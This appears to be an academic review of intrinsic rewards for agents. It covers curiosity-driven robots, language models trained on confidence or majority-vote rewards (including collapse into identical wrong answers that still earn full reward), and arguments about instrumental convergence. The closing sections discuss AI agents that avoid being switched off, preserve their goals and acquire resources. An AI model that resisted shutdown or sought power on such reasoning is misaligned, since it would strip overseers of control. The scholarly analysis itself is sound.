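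The best policy also changes with the reward, and a large environment has too many pairs of states to list. The model therefore learns to summarise each state $s$ as a short list of numbers, $B(s)$. It represents a task as $z$, the average of $r(s)B(s)$ over a sample of states, where $r(s)$ is the reward. For every $z$, it learns a policy and a second list, $F(s,a,z)$, which describes where that policy would go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying $F$ and $z$ term by term and adding the results gives the value of that action. If the lists are long enough and the data cover the whole environment, the policies are optimal for every reward.

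To calculate $z$, the agent needs the rewards of some sample states, which somebody normally supplies. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) point out that an agent that learns by trial and error has to find these rewards first, and they use the model's own policies to search for them. The policies can also improve with practice. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a few tens of episodes raised the performance of four methods 10% to 40% above their zero-shot level.

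Performance depends heavily on the training data. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work mostly collected this data with separate agents given intrinsic rewards, which may concentrate on parts of the environment that don't matter for any task. They instead let the model guide its own exploration. Their agent trains several copies of $F$ and follows a policy whose value the copies disagree about. On simulated control tasks, it needed less data to learn good policies than agents with other exploration methods did. This objective is also self-referential, but it is tied to tasks, because it reduces the agent's uncertainty about how well its policies would do at them.

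To control complicated bodies, researchers have turned to human data. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues argue that unsupervised exploration is unlikely to find useful behaviour in a high-dimensional, unstable body. A simulated humanoid with 23 powered joints has far more ways to fall over than to walk, and an objective that rewards novelty does not favour walking.

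Tirinzoni and colleagues' model, Meta Motivo, collects experience by trying out its current policies, with no bonus for novelty. A second network learns to distinguish the model's movements from motion-capture recordings of people, and the model is rewarded for movements that resemble the recordings. Meta Motivo could then track movements, reach poses and maximise new rewards without further training. It was competitive with methods designed for specific tasks and beat other unsupervised methods.

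*A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) points out that this method isn't strictly unsupervised, because it uses human demonstrations, though unlabelled ones. *BFM-Zero* (2025) similarly combines practice in a simulator with motion capture, and according to the survey it was the first of these models to work on real humanoid robots. Its designers also added rewards for smooth movement and penalties for strain on the joints. The humanoid results are good evidence that an agent can prepare for many tasks without knowing any of them, but weak evidence for intrinsic exploration, since people supplied much of the information about which movements are worth learning.

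### Whether the benchmarks favour novelty and movement

Walking, running and jumping are a large part of the benchmarks for simulated bodies, and an agent that seeks new states has to move. Rajeswar and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap affects scores. Agents that kept their exploration policy did slightly better at the walker's tasks and much better at the four-legged robot's, but worse at reaching with the arm. For the arm, agents pretrained with random actions or competency objectives did better than those that had sought novelty.

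The arm's tasks also give reward only near the target, whereas the walking tasks reward progress continuously. A policy that keeps taking the arm to unfamiliar places may never hold it near the target long enough to find the reward. So the results don't show whether the exploration policy failed because the task didn't call for movement or because the rewards were hard to find.

Keller and colleagues' agents learn their task policies from scratch, so a habit of moving around can't directly raise their scores. Novelty-seeking still helps them if rewards are hard to reach, as they are in Craftax, where achievements involve finding resources and making new things from them. Matusch and colleagues warn that the score a curious agent earns incidentally is a workable measure in linear games such as Super Mario Bros., but may fail where many tasks are possible. If Craftax favours novelty, the agents'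 51% is more disappointing than it would otherwise be.

The environment also hardly changes between pretraining and testing, as Rajeswar and colleagues acknowledge, which makes it easier for a world model to help. They added delays, noise and changes to the robot's body in the testing phase. With mild changes, the pretrained four-legged robot still did better after 100,000 steps of practice than an agent trained from scratch in the altered environment for a million steps. Under the most severe changes, they report no similar advantage over pretraining with random actions.

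Researchers can also use knowledge of the tasks when they choose the objective. Laskin and colleagues tuned each method's settings and kept those that performed best, and Rajeswar and colleagues picked an objective that had done well in some of the benchmark's domains. The best of Keller and colleagues' 24 objectives in a given environment can likewise be identified only from the scores. An agent facing unknown goals would have to commit to one objective beforehand, so choosing the objective on one set of environments and testing it on another would give a fairer estimate.

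A benchmark that did not favour movement would include tasks such as keeping a room at a steady temperature, carrying a full glass without spilling it, and waiting beside a door until someone arrives. Curious agents might still do well at these if they kept only their world model, because knocking over many glasses teaches an agent a lot about how to keep one upright.

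## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Mathematics problems avoid this bias because neither movement nor novelty earns marks. Since 2025, researchers have used them to test a self-referential objective on *language models*, neural networks that write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They train a model by rewarding it for being confident, or for giving the same answer repeatedly, without using the correct answers, and then measure how many problems it gets right.

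Unlike most of the robots, these models have already learned a great deal before they are rewarded for confidence. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, which includes many solved problems. If its scores then rise under a confidence reward, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliably applying what it learned in pretraining.

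### Entropy, self-certainty and votes

At each step $t$, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a response of $T$ tokens for the low entropy of these distributions, $p_t$:

$$R_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

They point out that most exploration methods maximise entropy, whereas this objective minimises it. The main risk is therefore the dark-room problem, in which an agent settles into predictable situations, rather than the noisy-television problem, in which it is drawn to random noise.

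Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use *self-certainty*, the average divergence between a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability, and the model's own distribution:

$$R_{\text{certainty}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

For a vocabulary of only two tokens, the two rewards in bits would be:

| Probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
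|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.47 | 0.74 |
| 99% and 1% | −0.08 | 2.33 |

Negative entropy can't rise above zero, whereas self-certainty keeps growing as the unlikely token becomes less likely.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward agreement instead. The model answers each question many times, and each response $y$ earns

$$R_{\text{vote}}(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if its answer is the most common one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

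This works only for questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

All three rewards are self-referential, because two models can receive different rewards for the same answer to the same question. Most of the experiments use GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty usually discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

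### What a majority vote amplifies

If a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five samples is right about 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Training on the majority answer therefore tends to strengthen whichever answer the model already gives more often.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how much. If the leading answer has probability $p$, and one round of training runs to completion, its new probability is

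$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. If that answer is wrong, the right one falls from 40% to 3%.

Average scores can still improve. Suppose a test has 100 such questions, and the model is right 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40. It scores 52% on average. After enough training, it would always get the 60 right and the 40 wrong, scoring 60%. It would gain those eight points just by always giving the answer it already gave more often.

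He and colleagues prove that voting makes a model converge on its initial leading answer, and they argue that other confidence rewards similarly sharpen its initial preferences. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a related result for voting. However, the theorem assumes that the leading answer never changes, which is already much of the conclusion. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stage of training in which a correct answer loses its majority, after which the reward is no longer reliable.

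Better evidence for sharpening comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 questions, one at a time, with an entropy reward. Training changed the model's most likely answer from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only raised the probability of the model's original answer.

Zuo and colleagues give a different explanation for why voting works on hard questions. If the right answer is 7 and the model answers 3, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the vote wrongly picks 3, but the last three responses still correctly get no reward. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the vote was initially right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. But this doesn't explain the improvement. In the example, only the two 3s are rewarded, so GRPO will make that answer more likely however accurate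 the zeros are. If the model later gets the question right, that is probably because of something it learned from other questions.

### Gains in mathematics and coding

The scores rose, sometimes by a lot. In the table, "7B" means 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the result when the same training rewarded correct answers instead, where the researchers reported one. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

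| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | |
| Vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | |
| Vote | Llama 3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% | |
| Entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 27.0% | |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
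| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-14B | MATH-500 | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% |

The voting and entropy results in the table come from models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Models trained by voting on one test also improved on others, so the training did more than make their answers to particular questions consistent. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

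Some of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest questions and 36.3% on medium-difficulty ones, which suggests that something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% on these questions, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. Before training, the model had probably often rambled or failed to present an answer properly.

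To test whether better formatting explained the gains, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained other copies of their models with a reward for correct format alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 15.6% on AIME 2024 with this reward, compared with 27.0% with the entropy reward. So rewarding confidence did more than fix the format, although on 30 questions the difference is only three or four correct answers.

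GSM8K is the only test for which Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the models on separate questions. On that test, the format reward did better than the entropy reward for three of the six models. With the entropy reward, a Mistral model gained 11 points, and none of the others gained more than 1.1. All six were *instruct* models, which developers have already trained to follow instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *No Free Lunch* that confidence rewards did little for such models.

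The coding result is more surprising, because Zhao and colleagues had trained the 3B model only on mathematics. Self-certainty raised its programming score by six points, while rewards for correct answers didn't raise it at all. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also did better with self-certainty, scoring 9.9% compared with 5.6% when rewarded for correct answers. But the advantage disappeared in larger Qwen2.5 models. Rewards for correct answers led by a point at 7B, and the scores were almost equal at 14B. The 3B model's gain also depended on the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Without the penalty, its programming score fell to 8.1%, lower than before training.

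### Collapse into confident error

A model can get the maximum reward from voting by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. At first, the model's scores on other tests rose as fast as those of a model trained with the correct answers. They peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same answer to every question.

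In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-3B model trained by voting could still work out the right answer but did not give it. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned the full reward because all the model's samples agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under voting in three Qwen models, including one with 8 billion parameters.

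Confidence rewards can also fail. Zhang and colleagues tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards on several models. Scores generally rose for about 20 updates, then declined and eventually fell below their starting level, although a Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had reported stable training with self-certainty on the same problems and one of the same models, so when the decline begins seems to depend on details of the set-up.

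To study how far this training can scale, He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varied the main training settings. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. A reward for the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models trained with voting or self-certainty rewards declined more slowly, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates.

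The size of the training set mattered more. Over 600 updates, models trained by voting on 32 or 128 questions didn't collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. He and colleagues suggest that a model can settle its answers to a few questions separately, without changing much else. This would help explain why training on small test sets looked so successful. Stopping early can also prevent collapse, and Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop. Developers would then use an external measure of competence to decide how long to train on the intrinsic objective.

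He and colleagues also found that the models that lasted longest before collapsing gained most from later training with correct answers. This resembles Lewandowski and colleagues' speculation that sustaining an intrinsic objective shows a capacity for other goals. But the comparison covered only seven models. He and colleagues also define the collapse as starting when the rewards stop matching the correct answers, so finding that point requires those answers, although they describe the measure as not needing them. The intrinsic reward could not be used to detect the collapse, because it kept rising as the models got worse.

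### Rewards decided by a coin toss

A control experiment also raises doubts about the gains. In 2025 Rulin Shao and coworkers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, versus 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

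A random reward says nothing about which responses are better, so its effects ought to cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations for why they didn't:

- The training algorithm limits the size of each update, and this *clipping* may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.
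- The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers.
- The effect may depend on how strong the model is, since the bias from clipping seems too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

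The starting score may also be misleading. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt wording, so part of an apparent gain may be recovery from a poor prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the rewards nor the tokens contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have triggered something the model had already learned.

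All this weakens the best-known results for voting, since Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B throughout, and Zuo and colleagues got their largest gain on AIME 2024 with the same model. But confidence rewards can still outperform random ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, its performance deteriorated severely, whereas self-certainty improved it.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over five tests, its scores were:

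| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Correct format | 52.8% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
| Vote | 55.9% |
| Entropy | 57.7% |

Random rewards therefore account for about a third of the gain from the entropy reward, and they did almost exactly as well as rewards for the correct format. The rest seems to come from rewarding confidence.

### What the training adds to pretraining

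Confidence rewards work only if the pretrained model is already confident in some correct answers. Zhao and colleagues couldn't raise the near-zero score of a Llama 3.2-3B model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment with questions of varying difficulty, the model gained 45 points on the easiest questions but only 17 on the hardest.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by He et al., who picked 32 questions on which nearly all of a model's initial majority votes were wrong and trained the model to agree with those votes. Its scores on AIME 2024 and another competition test still improved. The model can hardly have learned mathematics from rewards for wrong answers, so the training must have changed something more general, such as how reliably it finished its reasoning or committed to an answer.

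Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on AMC, a set of competition problems, by more than sharpening each answer separately could explain, but it needn't have learned any new mathematics to do so. After training by voting on these problems, its average score was more than 20 points higher than the score of its initial majority votes. Sharpening alone could only have brought the average up to the level of those votes, as the example with 100 questions shows. Better habits, however, could raise the score on many questions at once, including ones where the vote was initially wrong because most responses had gone astray.

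A confidence reward might also prepare a model to learn from an external one, as intrinsic pretraining prepared simulated robots. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for self-certainty on its first pass through the problems and for correct answers on its second. It scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for a model rewarded for correct answers on both passes. The difference is 14 questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

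On this evidence, rewarding confidence mostly brings out competence that the model gained in pretraining. The experiments mainly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models might behave differently. A model could also, in principle, get better at mathematics without outside information, since the answers follow from the questions, and a person can learn a lot by working alone and checking each step. But checking can show a person that their preferred answer is wrong, while a vote among a model's answers only identifies the most common one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to test answers, so a popular wrong answer can be overruled and the reward no longer depends only on the model's agreement with itself.

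## Instrumental convergence and its limits

The experiments on robots and language models tested whether training on an intrinsic objective produces competence. The claim about motives concerns agents that can already plan and have an intrinsic objective as their final goal, the thing they want for its own sake. Such an agent might study engineering or earn money to help it learn more or sustain more interactivity. Researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI have developed a version of this argument that applies to agents with almost any final goal.

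### Similar means to different ends

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies, which it called drives. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because achieving them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

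Bostrom lists five such means. An agent has a reason to survive, because it can then keep working towards its final goal. It also has a reason to keep that goal, because a future self with a different goal would work towards something else. Better cognition improves its decisions, better technology gets more out of the same materials, and energy and matter are useful for nearly any project. For example, an agent calculating digits of π and an agent counting the grains of sand on a beach would both do worse if someone switched them off, and both could use more computers.

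An agent doesn't have to value these means in themselves. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example that everyone on a plane has bought a ticket, but they did so to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, an agent that values its survival only as a means will give it up whenever that serves its goal better.

Bostrom also describes exceptions. Knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store, so an agent with reliable expert advice may not bother to acquire it. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, for which it now has less use. Agents may even have reasons to change their final goals, for instance to convince others that they will keep a promise. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require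 an agent to preserve its goals at all.

### Agents whose final goal is intrinsic

The argument seems to fit a knowledge-seeking agent very well. To learn as much as possible about the universe, it would need telescopes, particle detectors, electricity and a lot of time. To get them, it would have to understand engineering and perhaps finance. Better cognition would also let it extract more information from each observation.

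An interactivity-seeker has a different reason to expand. Under the capacity theorem, the most interactivity an agent can sustain by itself depends on its memory and computation, so an agent with twice the capacity could sustain roughly twice as much. More hardware would always raise this limit, which gives the agent a lasting reason to acquire computers. A π-calculator also has such a reason, but an agent that wants to make one cup of tea hardly does.

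However, some self-referential objectives give an agent a reason to become less able. Suppose an agent earns reward for each bit it learns and loses none for forgetting. It could read 1,000 random digits (about 3,320 bits), erase its memory of them, and read them again for the same reward. An agent whose objective was to hold as much knowledge as possible would never do this. A language model rewarded only for being confident would need even less ability, since it could give the same answer to every question.

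The agent must also look far enough ahead. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, the policies planned ten actions at a time. An agent with that horizon would never start building a computer factory, because the first ten steps would only use up resources and the benefits would all come later. The agent must also understand its own situation. Arbital points out that an agent won't automatically see the use of more computing power unless it knows that it is a program that does better on better hardware, although it could learn to seek computing power if having more happened to bring more reward during training.

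### Why indifference offers no protection

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and the resources in a region determine which actions it can take there. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total:

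$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there.

An agent can have reason to use a region it doesn't care about. Suppose a knowledge-seeker cares only about what it sees through its telescope, and is indifferent to a nearby meadow. The telescope needs two full batteries, and the agent has one. It can use that battery to build solar panels in the meadow, which will recharge it and charge a second one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this, which returns the resources it uses and adds more, a *cheap lunch*. They prove that if a strategy leaves enough resources unused to carry out a cheap lunch in a region the agent doesn't care about, doing so never lowers the agent's total utility. If the extra resources also make a better strategy possible elsewhere, as they do for the telescope,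 every optimal strategy must get them somehow.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are not mathematically difficult, that the division into independent regions isn't entirely realistic, and that a better model would treat the agent as part of its environment. The last limitation matters for an interactivity-seeker because its main reason to gather resources is to enlarge itself, and their model cannot represent an agent that grows.

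### Counting outcomes

Other theorems concern an agent's options. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, and the right door lets the agent pick any of three others. The four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and going right is optimal with probability 3/4. If the outcome on the left is being switched off, staying on is optimal for three quarters of randomly chosen goals.

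The best-known theorems of this kind come from *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a detailed account of them. Turner and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states, each with its own reward, and define the power that an agent has in a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s)-R(s)\right]$$

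Here $V^*(s)$ is the best possible return from $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now, and the average is over all the reward functions that the agent might have. Power is how well the agent can expect to do from a state before its goal is known. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent keeps its chosen outcome forever, its power is 0.5 just behind the left door and 0.75 just behind the right door.

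The theorems don't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the right door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. They conjecture that agents that give enough weight to the distant future will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

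Rearranging rewards among states makes little sense for a self-referential objective. If an agent is rewarded for seeing something new, each state has to include the contents of its memory. Most rearrangements would then reward unfamiliar rooms in some cases and familiar ones in others, with no pattern, so they would not describe a curious agent. The theorems are about what most reward functions favour, and curiosity is one particular reward function. The fact that a curious agent would learn nothing while switched off is a better guide to whether it would avoid being switched off.

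Both sets of theorems also assume an agent that always finds the best strategy, so they can't explain how an agent becomes competent. They could support the claim about motives only through better cognition, one of the means on Bostrom's list, and neither model includes an agent that improves its own cognition.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to an inference in Bostrom's thesis, because something might be valuable for an agent to have but not rational for it to pursue. Gallow would find a billion pounds useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and would likely fail. An agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its cognition first, since that would delay the milk. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the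 related problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

Some people reply that acquiring resources and skills would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say which actions have small drawbacks for an agent without assuming something about its desires.

Gallow then investigates what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were random. He assumes that every way the world could go has the same expected value for the agent, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that the agent's desire for one world reveals nothing about its desire for another. In any choice between two plans with different expected consequences, the agent is then as likely to prefer one as the other. However, he finds three biases.

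One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose a certain outcome or either of two 50/50 gambles, each between two other outcomes, and its desires for the five outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. It picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32% of the time. A gamble's value is the average of two desires, so it varies less than the value of a single outcome, which is therefore more often the best of the three options and also more often the worst. Gallow suspects that this bias, if anything, counts against cognitive improvement, because an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it has become smarter.

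An agent with random desires also tends to keep them. Suppose it can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. It compares the better of two outcomes with a single outcome, so it is more likely to keep its desires. If the values it assigns to the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

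The remaining bias is towards having more choices later, as in the example of the doors. If a game offers an agent five prizes on successive days and ends when it takes one, the agent will take the first prize only if it is the best of the five, so it waits with a probability of 4/5. But Gallow shows that a preference for more choices is not a preference for survival. In one example, an agent can either accept certain survival, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option and many begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires that commits itself to a plan in advance is much more likely to play.

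Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, better technology or more resources. This is a strong objection to the claim that rationality alone leads agents to pursue these things, but a weaker objection to the claim about motives, because an agent with an intrinsic objective does not have random desires. The agent playing Russian roulette might happen to prefer a world in which it dies in the third round. A knowledge-seeker would take the safe option unless it had almost nothing left to learn. Gallow concludes that people need to investigate what desires AI systems are likely to have. For an intrinsic objective, they can do some of that by reading its definition.

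His distinction between what is valuable and what is worth pursuing still applies. A telescope would be useful to an agent that seeks knowledge, but if it takes ten years to build and a library is next door, the agent may learn more by reading.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of convergence. He treats a situation as the set of *lotteries*, or probabilities of various outcomes, that the agent could bring about. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers the same lotteries and some additional ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the situation with more power. If the additional lotteries would let the agent do at least slightly better at any goal it might have, it is practically certain to choose that situation.

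Survival and information roughly fit this definition of power. A living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, and an agent with new information can always ignore it. Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its value trivial. Tarsney replies that his theorems are simple but informative, because they imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. For example, an agent that expects a utility of 0.5 in its present situation and 0.75 in a more powerful one will try to reach the second if the risk of ending up with 0 on the way is below one in three.

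Few real choices fit the definition, because most actions open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof uses an agent that, before a lottery, can either rule out one outcome or make one more likely. With four outcomes, ruling one out leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3, while favouring one gives it a chance of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get.

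| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy benefits more from protection against the worst outcome, while one whose goal is hard to satisfy benefits more from help reaching the best. Neither kind of power is greater in general.

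Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. It predicts much less about agents with rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable things, such as a quiet life. He adds that even near-absolute power may not tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good without it. This arguably describes an interactivity-seeker that is close to the limit of its hardware and in a room where nobody disturbs it.

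### Dreamland

Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim than the one at issue here. He argues that nobody has shown that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that people can value money without robbing banks, because they value other things too. An agent could become very competent and stop well short of disempowering anyone, so someone who accepted Thorstad's argument could still accept the claim about motives.

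But two of Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues apply here as well. He argues that the number of rearrangements that favour an action is a poor guide to whether an actual agent will take it. Someone who sees an old lady about to cross the road could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging that person's values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because people don't get their values at random, and neither do agents that learn them in training. A defender could say that the rearrangements are only a way to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, which is how Tarsney uses them. That is reasonable when the goals are unknown, but the designer of a curious robot knows what its goal is.

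Thorstad's other relevant objection is a thought experiment that adds a place called Dreamland to the agent's options. Dreamland contains many states, all of them harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If a third door in the doors example led to 100 of these states, each with its own randomly drawn reward, the best of the 104 outcomes would be in Dreamland with a probability of about 96%. If the counting argument works, designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

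Defenders of the argument could respond that a clever agent would see that the 100 states are much the same and wouldn't value them so differently. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states, and the conclusion about being switched off depends on that method too. Counting only the differences that matter to the agent seems right, but it requires an assumption about what the agent wants, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

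An agent that seeks interactivity has no need to see through Dreamland, because internal activity can satisfy its objective. The agents in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment had only their own actions as an environment, and some sustained their interactivity. Such an agent might need very little skill in the outside world.

Bostrom anticipated something like this when he considered the suggestion that a superintelligence without competitors would need only enough hardware to run its mind and a virtual reality, which he called "entirely unwarranted". More computers would let the superintelligence run faster and for longer, and more matter would let it build backups and defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use distant resources to protect that region. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it had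 made 32.

How much this matters to an agent in a dark room depends on how heavily it discounts the future. Suppose it scores one point a year and has a 1% chance each year of permanently losing its power supply. It can then expect about 100 points in total. If going out and building defences would reduce the risk to 0.1%, it could expect about 1,000, so it would have a strong reason to learn about generators, weather and burglars. But if each year counts for 10% less than the one before, the expected total is about 9.2 without defences and 9.9 with them. That is a gain of only 8%, which the agent would lose if building the defences took a year or two of interactivity.

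Bostrom's reply also depends on advanced technology that makes resources extremely easy to obtain. He accepts that agents without this technology may often find expansion not worth the effort, and that rivals affect the argument in ways nobody fully understands. His reply therefore works best for patient agents already far more capable than people.

### From useful means to general competence

Even if an agent with an intrinsic goal pursues computers and electricity, it needn't become good at much else. Arbital warns that showing a strategy would help an agent isn't enough to show the agent would choose it, because another strategy may help more. For example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. An agent that needs memory chips could learn physics, chemistry and manufacturing, or it could order the chips. If the owners of a data centre already supply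 everything it needs, it only has to avoid annoying them.

How widely competent the agent becomes depends on the obstacles it faces. An agent that has to defend its power supply against floods, thieves and competing agents for a century will need to know a lot about the world, and much of that knowledge would be useful for other goals. Bostrom argues that the incentive to improve cognition is extremely strong in the special case where an agent has a nearly unlimited goal and could become the first superintelligence, because better cognition might let it shape the whole future to suit that goal.

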